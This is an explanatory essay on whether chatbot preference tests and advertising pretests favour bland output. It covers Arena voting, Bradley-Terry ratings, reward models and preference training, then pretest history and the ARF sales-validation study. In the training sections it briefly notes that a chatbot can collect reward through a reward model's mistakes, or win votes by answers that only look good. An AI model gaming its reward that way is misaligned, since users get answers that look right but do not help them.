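# Whether preference tests make chatbots bland, compared with the record of advertising pretests

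## How advertising pretests and chatbot preference tests work

A pretest, which the advertising trade also calls a copy test, is a trial of an advertisement on a sample audience before the advertiser pays to run it. In a chatbot preference test, people read two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they like better. AI companies use these choices to rank finished chatbots and to train new ones. Critics have long complained that pretests favor bland commercials, and many people now make the same complaint about chatbot preference tests. How far the complaint holds depends a good deal on who judges, what they see, what questions they answer, and how their answers are combined into one score.

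### From sample audience to airtime

Pretests come late in the making of an ad. Pechmann and Andrews, in *copy test methods to pretest advertisements*, place them after the focus groups that screen ideas and rough drafts, and before the surveys that track an ad already in the media. Advertisers therefore use pretests to decide whether to run a finished or nearly finished commercial. Ginsburg (2005), in *How It's Done*, a handbook for American advertisers, advises testing only when the advertiser needs support for a decision to air the ad.

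Pretests usually sample about 100 people per ad, according to Ginsburg, and more if the advertiser wants to look at separate groups. Some are much larger. For the US government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, interviewers recruited 600 teenagers per ad, mostly over one weekend in about 40 shopping malls. Half of them, picked at random, watched the ad by itself twice in a row, and the other half did not see it. The viewers told the interviewer what the ad was about and rated it for believability, attention and strength of argument. The researchers compared those ratings with norms, the typical scores of earlier ads. Then both groups answered questions about their beliefs on drugs and their intention to use them. The researchers recommended an ad for airing if it significantly strengthened an antidrug belief or weakened the intention to use drugs, and advised against it if it moved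 either one the wrong way. The rule did not consider whether viewers liked the ad.

The ARSgroup, a commercial testing company that had run more than 40,000 tests, invited 400 to 1,000 people to judge what they believed was a television pilot. Before watching, they chose the products they would like to win in a raffle from lists of brands. They then watched the program, with the test commercial among other ads, and chose again. The raw score was the percentage who chose the advertised brand afterwards minus the percentage who chose it before, so a brand that went from 20% to 26% would score 6. The company then adjusted the score for the brand's market share, using a secret formula.

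That raffle measures persuasion, one of the three kinds of measure that matter most here. Persuasion scores record whether an ad changes people's view or choice of the brand, recall scores whether they remember the ad, and liking scores whether they enjoyed it. Haley and Baldinger give the wording of typical questions in *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project*, a report on a study by the Advertising Research Foundation. For recall, the interviewer names a type of product and asks whether the viewer remembers a commercial for it, and for which brand. For persuasion, the viewer rates the brand on a six-step scale from "excellent" to "poor". For liking, the viewer picks one of five statements, from "I liked it very much" down to "I disliked it very much". Testers can score the same liking answers as an average or as the "top box", the share of viewers who ticked the highest step.

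Finally, the advertiser uses the score to decide what to air, comparing it with either a norm or the score of a rival ad for the same brand. Haley and Baldinger describe two ways of choosing between rival ads. In the scientific approach, the advertiser sets a level of statistical significance in advance and relies on judgment if neither ad meets it. In the pragmatic approach, the advertiser runs whichever ad scored higher, even by a single point. They explain that managers lean toward the pragmatic approach because a manager who airs the lower-scoring ad will have to justify that choice to superiors if sales fall, whereas one who airs the higher-scoring ad can defend it with research. When managers choose this way, even a slight bias in the measure toward or against safe ads can determine which ad runs.

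### How votes become ratings

The best-known preference evaluation of chatbots is Arena, a public website first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. The designers asked for comparisons because they saw no way to get so many strangers to grade by the same standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

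To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each chatbot gets a score *s*, and the model assumes that

P(chatbot 1 beats chatbot 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*₂ − *s*₁)).

Two chatbots with equal scores have an even chance of winning a vote, and a chatbot that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time. The computer looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The displayed scores use a scale borrowed from chess. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about ten to one. A chatbot that wins 60% of its votes against another is about 70 points ahead.

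The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between chatbots' ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change its predictions. A pretest can show that a single ad falls below a norm, but a Bradley-Terry rating cannot show that two chatbots both answered badly. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves "both bad" votes out of its analysis and counts a tie as half a win for each chatbot. It also notes that the vote data do not identify the voters. A chatbot that a loyal minority loves can therefore get the same rating as one that everyone finds mediocre.

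Companies also use the site much as advertisers use a pretest. Arena's *FAQ* says some models on the site have codenames because their makers have not released them yet. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company may enter several variants of an unreleased model. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, unless the company withdraws it first, and reports the results privately to the company, which can then decide which variant to release.

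### How votes train a chatbot

Training a chatbot on votes has a stronger effect than using votes to choose among finished variants, because training changes how likely the chatbot is to give each possible answer.

A chatbot starts as a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. Its makers usually then train it on good example answers. Next, raters compare pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. When asked who is president of South Africa, one chatbot replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

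The developers use many such choices to build a reward model, which scores answers as people would. They typically take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, this time scoring answers instead of chatbots, so that the gap between two answers' scores corresponds to the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. The reward model can then score answers that no human has seen.

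Preference training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn more reward. With nothing to hold it back, as Liu and colleagues explain, the chatbot may drift far from where it started and collect reward through the reward model's mistakes without getting any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. They maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the penalty a further job: it helps keep the answers varied and stops the chatbot from settling on a single high-reward answer.

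This problem has an exact solution. For a given request, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β).

β is the price of moving away from the starting model. When it is high, the chatbot stays close to its old habits and takes only a little notice of the reward. When it is low, small differences in reward turn into large differences in behavior. (Some papers define β the other way up, as a multiplier on the reward.) Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to derive DPO, a method that trains the chatbot directly on the raters' choices and needs no separate reward model. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula describes what the training aims at.

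Lowering β can make a chatbot strongly favor one answer even when raters are almost evenly split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine two answers that split raters 51 to 49. With no penalty, the chatbot that earns the most reward always gives the majority's answer. With a penalty, and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the majority's answer 51% of the time at β = 1, about 60% at β = 0.1 and about 98% at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where the minority's answer almost disappears, preference collapse.

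The starting probability matters just as much. If the starting model uses one phrasing nine times as often as another and raters like both equally, the trained model keeps the nine-to-one ratio. Some of what people dislike in a trained chatbot's prose may therefore come from the text it learned from rather than from raters' preferences.

### What "bland" can mean

People who call an ad or a chatbot bland may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

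The claim may be that the test favors inoffensive work, picking what nobody minds over what some people love and others dislike. To check this, a researcher needs individual ratings, because an average of 3 out of 5 can mean that everybody gave a 3 or that half gave a 5 and half a 1. The researcher then has to see whether divisive options lose to inoffensive ones more often than differences in quality would explain.

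Answers may also be hedged, meaning full of stated uncertainty and limits. Hedging differs from evasiveness, which is not answering, and from vagueness, which is answering without specifics. It can be right when the facts are uncertain. Its effect on ratings is hard to isolate. In the South African example, the winning answer hedged, but it was also longer and included the correct name, so it is impossible to tell from that pair alone which of these the rater was rewarding.

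In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) use an AI model to mark which answer in each of many pairs shows more of a trait, such as admitting uncertainty, and check how often human voters chose that answer. Their strength measure multiplies the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait. If one answer hedges more in half of all pairs, and voters choose the more hedged answer in 60% of those, the agreement beyond chance is 0.2 and the strength is 0.1. A negative number means that voters tend to choose the answer with less of the trait. The method finds only correlations, as Findeis and colleagues point out, so a trait can score well because it often appears with something else that voters want. A stronger test would show raters two versions of the same answer that differ only in the hedge.

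The claim that raters favor "typical" text means that they lean toward whichever of two texts has more conventional wording and ideas. Good texts are often conventional in some respects, so researchers need to test this claim on pairs of equally good answers. They can check whether raters favor the answer to which a base model assigns the higher probability.

Finally, a chatbot is uniform if it gives nearly the same reply to a request each time, even though many different replies would do. A vote on a single pair can't reveal this, because the voter sees only one answer from each side. Even a bold and surprising answer may be the one that everybody gets. To find out whether preference training makes a chatbot more uniform, researchers have to sample many answers to the same request before and after the training and measure their spread. One measure is entropy, which is high when the probability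 is spread over many answers and low when a few answers have nearly all of it.

### Approval and the outcome it stands for

None of the four would matter much to an advertiser if the approved ads sold the most, or to a chatbot's users if the approved answers helped them the most. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome it stands in for. It is separate from reliability, which is whether repeating the test gives the same score. Pechmann and Andrews report that the ARSgroup's score had a test–retest correlation of 0.93, which makes it very reliable, but reliability alone would not make it a forecast of sales. The company published studies linking its score to purchases, but nobody outside could replicate them without the secret adjustment.

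An advertising pretest could measure its audience's reactions accurately and still mislead. Many pretests show an ad to people who have agreed to pay attention, unlike viewers at home. Pechmann and Andrews add that the tests usually miss what people say to one another about an ad and what happens as it runs for months, and often don't record actual purchases. A test can also measure something that doesn't matter to buyers. Marketing Dictionary's *Copy Testing* quotes the researcher Horace Schwerin's objection to recall scores, that a claim can be "well remembered but completely unimportant to the prospective buyer".

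Chatbot votes have a similar gap. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena visitors' votes agreed well with experts' votes, which is a reason to trust them as a record of which answer people prefer when they read it. But a visitor can vote before running the code, following the advice or checking the fact. When an error takes work to find, the vote measures how good the answer looks. Training a chatbot on such votes makes this problem worse than using them to rank chatbots does, because training steers the chatbot toward answers that score well, including any that do so by mistake.

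### The same ratings, different winners

Even a test with a perfect sample and honest raters needs a way to combine their scores. For example, raters might score two commercials or two chatbot answers, A and B. A gets 4 out of 5 from 80% of raters and 3 from the rest. B gets 5 from 40% of raters and 2 from the rest.

| How the scores are combined | Option A | Option B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
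| Average score | 3.8 | 3.2 | A |
| Head-to-head vote | 60% | 40% | A |
| Share giving the top score | 0% | 40% | B |

A is the safe option, which nobody loves or dislikes. It wins on the average and in the vote, while B wins on the top box. So whether a test favors the safe option depends partly on how the responses are scored, which the raters never see. The sensible scoring method depends on the purpose. A brand that needs only a small share of buyers may do better with B, since the 60% who dislike the ad might never have bought anyway. A chatbot that gives everybody the same answer would serve those 60% badly if it chose B.

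Preference training can exaggerate a majority preference. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and raters prefer A by 60–40, then at β = 0.1, training on a reward model fitted to that vote produces a chatbot that gives A about 98% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects reduce the raters' judgments on each pair to a majority verdict before training, so a 60–40 vote is treated the same as a 95–5 vote.

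Votes also don't record how strongly people feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) observe that a ballot under ordinary voting rules does not show whether a person strongly prefers one option or is merely breaking a tie. This can harm a minority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would slightly prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, and vote accordingly. Training on these votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

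A divisive option can beat a mild one in a head-to-head vote if a majority prefers it. If B's proportions were reversed, so that 60% gave it 5 and 40% gave it 2, its average would rise to 3.8, the same as A's, and it would win the vote 60 to 40.

With many options, the advantage can swing back to the broadly acceptable one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given enough data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. If 60% of raters rank one of ten answers first and the rest rank it last, it wins 60% of its comparisons. If every rater ranks another answer third, that answer beats seven of its nine rivals and wins 78%. The reward model will therefore rank the second answer above the divisive one, although raters prefer the divisive one 60 to 40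 in a direct comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that the classic objection to the Borda count is that broad, middling approval can give bland options an edge over distinctive ones.

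## The complaint against pretesting and its famous examples

Advertising people were already arguing about pretests in the 1960s. The Thomson Organisation, a British media owner, gave annual prizes for papers on advertising research, and in 1967 it set the pretesting of press advertisements as a topic. Feldwick, in *A Revolutionary Challenge to Conventional Wisdom*, says the judges thought advertisers had become sophisticated at planning where ads should appear, and wanted the making of ads to catch up. Stephen King, head of advertising research at the agency J. Walter Thompson, began *Can research evaluate the creative content of advertising?* (1967) with the marketing manager, whose largest expense was usually advertising. He reasoned that to help with decisions on that scale, research would have to deal with what happens when the manager spends more or less. A score from a hundred viewers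 can't do that. King later wrote, in *Practical progress from a theory of advertisements*, that the arguments about advertising research sometimes seemed to be the only thing in marketing that wasn't changing.

Alan Hedges, a British market researcher, made the classic case against pretests in *Testing to Destruction* (1974). Hedges thought that advertisers overestimate how closely people look at ads. As Lumen Research's *47 years of the wrong type of ad research* recounts, the book follows a British housewife through a week in which she hardly thinks about floor polish and doesn't buy the new brand. In a test, by contrast, people watch a whole commercial and then answer detailed questions about it. Hedges argued that much of an ad's effect comes from "repeated brief and inattentive exposures", which are hard to study because asking about an ad draws attention to it. (Lumen Research sells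 eye-tracking, one of the remedies it recommends.)

Hedges wanted advertisers to keep doing research but to use it for diagnosis. Yakob, an advertising strategist, quotes his view that the best research tries to "heighten understanding rather than to provide a verdict". An agency that learns viewers think a car commercial is selling insurance can fix the commercial, whereas a verdict would only give the advertiser a reason not to run it. Hedges thought no test could give a reliable verdict, because the world is too complex and changes while researchers study it. He believed research helps most during planning, before anyone has thought of an ad.

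Advertisers kept asking research for verdicts. In the preface to a 1997 edition, Hedges admitted he had failed to rid the trade of the word "testing". A researcher writing for the marketing publisher WARC, 42 years after the book came out, describes a briefing where everyone nodded at Hedges's argument but hoped the research would make the decision for them. Haley and Baldinger's account of managers who use scores to defend their choices helps explain why advertisers still wanted verdicts.

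### Why a test might reject a good ad

The agency Wieden+Kennedy became famous for refusing to test its work. Yakob quotes its explanation from a 2010 book by the agency: "Someone likes red, another blue, so you get beige." This complaint that tests favor inoffensive work fits some kinds of research better than others. The agency was talking about focus groups, in which people discuss an ad together. If the agency then revises the ad to satisfy everyone, the result may well be bland. A survey that only scores finished ads can't blend them. It can pick a bland ad only if someone has already made one, and whether that ad wins depends on how the testers combine the scores.

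Critics also argue that viewers cannot report how an ad affects them. Wood points out in *Let's get emotional about ads* that standard tests ask people for considered judgments, such as how persuasive an ad was, although people often buy on gut feeling. Wood's company, BrainJuicer, worked with the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), the trade body for British agencies, to test 18 television ads that had already run. The nine that did worst on standard measures, including persuasion and the link to the brand, had brought larger business gains than the nine that did best. BrainJuicer also asked viewers to choose the photograph of a face that matched their feelings. The nine ads that scored as most emotional on this test had brought larger business gains than the nine least emotional.

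That is a small sample, and some viewers may have remembered the ads from television. The advertisers themselves had reported the business gains, and BrainJuicer sells the face test. If the result holds, viewers *can* report emotional effects when researchers ask in the right way, since choosing a face is a way of reporting a feeling. That would weaken part of the complaint and be a reason to change the questions but keep the pretest.

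The objection to testing rough drafts is easier to accept. Many agencies test a storyboard, a set of drawings of the main shots, before they spend money on filming. The copywriter Luke Sullivan, whom Yakob quotes, calls this "a bane to the industry". He objects most to research that decides how to say something rather than what to say. A drawing can convey a claim about a product fairly well, but it loses the acting, the music and the timing. Ads that depend on those are therefore at a disadvantage in a storyboard test against ads that make a plain claim. Testing the finished film removes this disadvantage, but by then the advertiser has already paid for the filming.

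An unusual ad may also need several viewings before people warm to it, because they judge a new commercial partly by what they expect from the product's advertising, and a test usually allows only one or two. Burden's *Case study*, an article on pretesting ads that break the mold, takes this "shock of the new" seriously but gives less weight to agencies' complaints. Burden says creative staff who think tests make all ads alike often rely on "industry myths" or on a bad experience many years ago.

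### Ogilvy's case for testing

David Ogilvy, who founded one of the best-known agencies and had worked as a researcher, thought advertisers should test almost everything, from the promise and the headline to the size of the ad and the amount they spend. Yakob reports that Ogilvy credited research with leading him to good ideas and saving him from "horrendous mistakes". A test that catches a confusing or offensive commercial may pay for itself by preventing such a mistake, even if it can't tell a good ad from a great one.

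In *Ogilvy on Advertising*, Ogilvy argued that researchers can find out which of several commercials will sell the most if they measure the right thing. He preferred to test whether an ad changes people's choice of brand, and he dismissed recall scores. He wrote that nobody had shown recall was related to sales, and that celebrity commercials usually scored above average on recall but below average on changing brand preference. He also suspected that recall tests measured how well people could put their memories into words. Copywriters could also cheat, and his partner David Scott said that all he had to do was "show a gorilla in a jock strap" to get a high recall score.

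Scott's joke doesn't fit well with the view that pretests in general favor bland work. A test of recall may favor stunts, while a test of how much viewers learned about the brand may favor a dull list of product features.

Some advertisers have tried to combine Ogilvy's enthusiasm with Hedges's caution. In Research Live's *PepsiCo man says ad research can hit the creative nail*, Tim McEntaggart, who ran consumer research for PepsiCo in Britain and Ireland, says a pretest can be a lump hammer that smashes an idea or a carpenter's hammer that helps build one. Hastings and Leathar had made a similar case in a 1987 journal article, *The creative potential of research*. They argued that research encourages creativity when it keeps advertisers in continuous contact with customers, but that advertisers too often treat it only as testing.

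### Cadbury's "Gorilla"

Critics of pretesting today most readily cite a 90-second British commercial for Cadbury Dairy Milk chocolate. A gorilla sits at a drum kit, listening to Phil Collins's "In the Air Tonight", and then joins in with the drum break. The ad doesn't show anyone eating chocolate. In the popular version of the story, the ad did very badly in research, Cadbury ran it anyway and sales soared.

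Chris Willingham of Fallon London, the agency that made the ad, and Lee Rolston, a marketing director at Cadbury, gave a more complicated account to D&AD (2008), a British organization that gives awards for design and advertising. Cadbury approached Fallon in March 2007, and the agency had a week to find an idea. Willingham remembers the team hearing the script and wondering whether its author, Juan Cabral, was mad. Fallon made the ad in April for broadcast in May, but Cadbury held it back until the end of August while it went through further research, four rounds in all.

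Neither Rolston nor Willingham gives a score, and Rolston's recollection is the closest thing to a summary of the results. The ad "didn't make much sense" in pretesting, Rolston says, but it drew out the feeling that Cadbury wanted and came across as "incredibly powerful". Willingham says the team needed a great deal of research to convince everyone at a fairly conservative company. By their account, the research delayed the ad but also helped its supporters get it on the air.

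Other accounts are harsher. In Levey's *Marketers Should Let Their Emotions Get The Better of Them*, Orlando Wood of BrainJuicer says the ad was criticized in its prelaunch test for its weak link to the brand. *Conversations That Matter* (2021), a webinar presentation from the agency Ogilvy, has a slide headed "Market Research Sees No Potential". A chart on the slide compares the ad with British norms for ease of understanding, relevance, persuasiveness and how much it told viewers about the brand. Beside it, Phil Rumbol, Cadbury's marketing director, is quoted as remembering someone saying, "You are never showing this ad". The chart's labels don't include the test's date or who ran it, and Rumbol doesn't identify the speaker in the quotation, who might have been a researcher or a superior at Cadbury. The presenter's company sells tests that measure brain activity.

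These accounts can all be true if viewers found the ad puzzling and uninformative but still felt strongly about it. In that case, "Gorilla" would have failed under a rule based on persuasion and passed under one based on emotional response. That supports the complaint that tests with standard questions underrate emotional ads. It gives little support to the idea that tests favor inoffensive ads, because none of these accounts mentions viewers who hated the ad.

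The sales figures are less clear than the legend. They differ in what they measure, and most come from people with a stake in the ad:

- IPA's *Cadbury's Dairy Milk* reports that the value of sales was 5% higher than a year before in the month of the launch, after a 7% fall earlier in 2007.
- WARC reported Cadbury's own estimate at the time, a rise of around 8% since the launch.
- Rolston told D&AD that sales rose about 9% in the short term.

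Part of that turnaround may come from the periods being compared. Cadbury recalled chocolate in mid-2006 because of salmonella contamination, so sales in early 2007 were compared with sales from before the recall, and sales in autumn 2007 with sales from after it. If the recall depressed sales in late 2006, the ad would look more successful than it was.

Figures for the whole company are an even worse guide to the ad's effect. The Independent's *Drumming gorilla aids revenues at Cadbury* credits the chocolate business's recovery to both the gorilla and the return of Wispa, a bar that sold some 20 million that year after four years off the shelves. Marketing Week's *Cadbury "gorilla" ad drives UK sales* attributes the British business's 5% growth largely to a 16% rise in the chewing gum market after Cadbury launched its Trident brand, and to strong chocolate sales in the second half of the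 year.

The success may not have lasted, either. In September 2008, *Dairy Milk gets the gorilla, but Galaxy gets the growth* (Foster, 2008) compared 2% growth in market share for Dairy Milk with 12% for its rival Galaxy. People remembered the gorilla better than Galaxy's advertising, which Foster calls "run of the mill". An ad can therefore be famous and memorable while a rival brand grows faster. Prices, promotions and new products could all have contributed to the gap, so the figures don't prove that the duller ads worked better.

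Byron Sharp of the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, an Australian center for marketing research, agrees in *Cadbury Gorilla Advertising Gets It Right* that the ad grabbed attention and rewarded repeated viewing. He also thinks that people in countries where Cadbury is a major brand recognized it by the purple background, which conflicts with the test result that Wood reports. But he objects that the ad connected Cadbury with gorillas, which hardly anyone thinks about when choosing chocolate. He therefore approved when Cadbury put the gorilla on displays near the chocolate in supermarkets. Sharp denies that the ad was a "roaring sales success" and says that the brand was recovering before it ran. He gives no figures for that recovery, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% fall that the IPA reports for earlier in 2007.

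The story that holds up is fairly modest. Dairy Milk's sales improved around the time the ad appeared, and the ad probably deserves some of the credit. It may also have done some harm later. Leavy argues in *Cadbury* that the ad's success made the company dependent on campaigns that didn't reflect the brand.

### Heineken and Stella Artois

Heineken was the standard example for an older generation. In the 1970s the agency Collett Dickenson Pearce promoted the lager in Britain with the line "Heineken refreshes the parts other beers cannot reach". Onlykutts' *Iconic Ads* says the copywriter, Terry Lovelock, received a one-word brief, "refreshment", and thought of the line at three in the morning. In the usual telling, focus groups rejected the ads, but the agency ignored the groups and the campaign was a great success.

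In a letter to the trade magazine Marketing Week, *Heineken didn't fail, consumers were confused*, the market researcher Alan Jarmain called this an "old chestnut". He accepted that the ads had done badly in focus groups but suggested that the wording had confused people. Heineken was almost unknown in Britain at the time, and British drinkers used "beer" to mean ale, not lager, so a line about "other beers" might have left them unsure what sort of drink Heineken was. The confusion disappeared once they saw it beside other lagers in shops and pubs. Jarmain also pointed out that Carlsberg calls itself "probably the best lager in the world" in Britain and the best beer elsewhere.

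This is guesswork, since Jarmain does not quote from the original research. But if the guess is right, the groups had found a problem with the wording, and their reaction had little to do with the ad's originality. Hedges would have called that a useful diagnosis. The campaign's success is also hard to measure. Jarmain says sales did well during the campaign but gives no figures. British drinkers were moving from ale to lager in those years, so a lager brand could sell more every year without gaining on its rivals.

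The story now circulates without documentation. The research company Millward Brown publicized a study of its pretest, Link, on the trade site Campaign Brief, in *Millward Brown reveals the most comprehensive advertising pre-testing validation ever conducted*. In the comments, one anonymous reader wrote that both the Heineken campaign and Guinness's "Surfer" had failed that test. Another anonymous reader denied that either had failed, and neither of them provided a test result.

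The evidence about Stella Artois is thinner still. From the 1980s its British advertising used the slogan "Reassuringly Expensive", and the beer went from a niche brand to the leader of its category. Tapestry Research says the commercial did poorly in a traditional pretest, whose report raised concerns about recall and comprehension. But Tapestry gives no scores and doesn't say who ran the test or when, and it tells the story on a page advertising its own test of emotional response.

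Several of these stories come from companies that sell other kinds of pretest. BrainJuicer and the presenter of the brain-activity tests use "Gorilla", and Tapestry uses Stella Artois, to argue that advertisers should replace the old test with theirs. The companies may be right about the old tests, but they have a reason to pick examples in which those tests failed. Other people then repeat the examples without checking them. A writer for Think with Google, for example, lists "Gorilla" among several celebrated campaigns and mentions having read that some of them "are said to have failed in pre-testing".

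### The ads that leave no story

Even if the documents confirmed every anecdote, they wouldn't show that pretests do more harm than good. An ad that fails a test usually never runs, so it has no sales record. If an advertiser overrules the test and the ad flops, nobody at the company or the agency wants to talk about it, so the stories people tell are about ads that failed the test and then succeeded.

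An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Advertisers test 1,000 commercials, and half pass. Of those that pass, 60% would sell well, compared with 20% of those that fail, so the test is very useful. The advertisers air every ad that passed, plus 50 that failed but somebody believed in.

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ads tested | 500 | 500 |
| Aired and sold well | 300 | 10 |
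| Aired and flopped | 200 | 40 |
| Never aired | 0 | 450 |

People in advertising would remember the 10 hits that the test had rejected, and conference speakers would cite them for decades. Yet an ad that passed was three times as likely to sell well as one that failed. If the test were worthless, and 40% of the ads in each group sold well, it would have rejected 20 hits instead of 10. Nobody could tell from the stories alone whether the test was useful, because that requires counting the flops.

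The missing ads can also make a test look better than it is. In the example, 20% of the 450 ads that never aired, or 90 ads, would have sold well. That is nine times the number of famous exceptions. No one will ever know which ads they were, so a critic who suspects that tests reject good ads could be right but unable to prove it.

Test companies face the same difficulty when they defend their product with sales data. Millward Brown compared the scores of 1,795 ads from 33 countries with sales in the eight weeks after each ad first aired. High-scoring ads were four times as likely as low-scoring ones to bring a large sales return, and 76% of the high scorers gained market share. This is far better evidence than a handful of anecdotes, although the company was checking its own test. But every ad in the study had aired. Many other low scorers were probably rejected, and those that aired may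 have been ones a manager had good reason to believe in. A commenter on Campaign Brief also asked how Millward Brown had chosen the 1,795 ads from a database that the commenter put at 45,000. To find out how the rejected ads would have performed, an advertiser would have to pay to run a random sample of them.

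## The Advertising Research Foundation's check of pretest scores against sales

The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an American trade body, found a cheaper way to check pretests than airing rejected ads. For its Copy Research Validity Project, which ended in 1990, it collected pairs of commercials that advertisers had already compared in sales experiments, then pretested them to see whether the one in each pair that had sold more also scored higher. Haley and Baldinger, who wrote up the project, called it the only public study with both extensive pretest scores and measured sales for new commercials for established brands.

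### Five pairs with a known winner

The project grew out of a 1977 speech by Ted Dunn, who suspected that the answer was in advertisers' own files. A committee spent three years asking for those files and got little, partly because companies kept their results secret. The committee then calculated that testing every kind of pretest properly would require 6,480 combinations and cost about $2 billion. Even a $750,000 version proved too expensive. Commercial testing firms eventually ran three of the six pretests at their own expense. ARF kept the firms' names secret, and the firms agreed not to advertise the results however well they did.

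The sales figures came from split-cable tests, in which a research company sends different commercials to matched groups of households in the same town and records what each household buys. *Case Studies in Advertising* calls the method a randomized field experiment because the company decides which households see which ad. If one group then buys more of the brand, the ad is the likely reason.

The committee wanted ten pairs of commercials, but by 1989 it had found five that met its conditions. Both commercials in a pair had to be new and for the same brand, since a big brand may get high recall and high sales whatever its ads are like. The advertiser could not be running other commercials in the test towns, or much print advertising, and had to have at least six months of sales data. In each pair, one ad had produced 8% to 41% more sales than the other. All five brands were established packaged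 goods, either food or health and beauty products.

Each pair then went through six pretests with 400 to 500 people in each, for a total of 12,000 to 15,000 interviews. Three of the pretests used ordinary television broadcasts. The other three took place in shopping centers near the split-cable towns, with shoppers who had not seen the ads. They watched a ten-minute program with one break of three commercials, then answered questions for about half an hour, some of them decoys about other products. In one of these pretests, interviewers asked about brands before and after the program. In another they asked only afterwards, and in the third they showed the commercial again before asking the questions.

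### How often the scores picked the winner

Haley and Baldinger first counted how often each measure gave the better-selling ad the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance. They then counted only the cases in which that ad led by a statistically significant margin. They used the 80% confidence level, which is looser than the 95% most researchers use, and put the success rate expected by chance at 20%.

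| What viewers answered | Better seller scored higher (luck: 50%) | Significantly higher (luck: 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| "One of the best I've seen recently" | 93% | 40% |
| How much they liked the ad, on average | 87% | 60% |
| Which brand they recalled, given the type of product | 87% | 47% |
| "Told me something new about the product" | 87% | 40% |
| How they rated the brand, on average | 84% | 37% |
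| "This advertising is boring" (reversed) | 73% | 20% |
| "This advertising is in poor taste" (reversed) | 60% | 33% |
| "Insults the intelligence of the average consumer" (reversed) | 53% | 40% |

These percentages are imprecise because most come from only 15 comparisons, five pairs in each of three pretests. Average liking was right in 13 of them and "one of the best" in 14. The 20% luck rate is also debatable. It fits a one-sided test, but in a two-sided test half of the lucky results would favor the wrong ad, so the rate for the right ad would be 10%.

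The questions closest to an actual purchase did poorly. The share of viewers who said they would "definitely" buy the brand was significantly higher for the better seller in only 5% of cases, and the share who named the brand as the one they were most likely to buy was significantly higher in 13%. The overall brand rating, which is also a persuasion measure, did much better, so the wording of a persuasion question evidently matters a good deal.

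Liking's success as a predictor of sales was the bigger surprise. Researchers had long believed that enjoyment had little to do with whether a commercial sold the product, and they could point to abrasive ads that had reportedly sold well. Haley and Baldinger offer several possible explanations from the researcher Alex Biel. Viewers may watch an ad they like more often, argue with it less, or carry their good feeling over to the brand. Biel had found five components of liking: ingenuity, meaningfulness, energy, warmth and whether the ad "rubs the wrong way". A bland commercial can do well on the last of these but will struggle with ingenuity and energy, so a liking score measures more than inoffensiveness.

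The "boring" question bears most directly on the complaint about pretests. Viewers found the better-selling ad less boring in 11 of the 15 comparisons. That partly supports the critics' view that dull ads sell less. But it also suggests that ordinary viewers can tell which ad is dull, so a pretest that includes this question needn't favor the dull ad. The evidence is weak, because the difference was statistically significant in only three comparisons, the number Haley and Baldinger would expect by chance. Answers about boredom also closely tracked answers about liking, so the question may have added little new information. When Haley and Baldinger added it to a formula for sorting winners from losers, the formula's accuracy fell from 87% to 83%.

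Picking the less offensive ad would have identified the better seller little more often than tossing a coin. The ad that fewer viewers thought in poor taste sold more in nine of 15 comparisons, and the ad that fewer thought insulting to the intelligence sold more in eight. The results also don't favor ads that work by mood alone, as "Gorilla" did. Viewers were more likely to say that the ad that sold less gave no facts and just created an image, though again in only nine of the 15 comparisons.

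Haley and Baldinger also compared averages, which tend to favor safe ads, with the top box, which tends to favor divisive ones. Across the questions scored both ways, averages identified the better seller 69.3% of the time and the top box 66.7%, too small a gap to matter. On the liking question, the average was significantly right in 60% of cases and the top box in 27%. Part of that gap may be statistical, since the top box doesn't count differences below the highest rating. Still, nothing in these five pairs suggests that advertisers would sell more by backing ads that a minority loves.

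Recall, persuasion and liking scores all predicted sales better after one viewing of a commercial than after two. If unusual ads need time to win people over, as Burden suggests, the second viewing should have improved the predictions. But the check covered only ten commercials, and possibly none was unusual enough to need a second viewing.

### How much could be luck

Haley and Baldinger tested 35 measures on a very small sample of five pairs. A useless measure has one chance in 32 of getting all five pairs right. Even if all 35 measures were useless, about one would get all five right in any given pretest, and about three would do so in at least one of the three shopping-center pretests.

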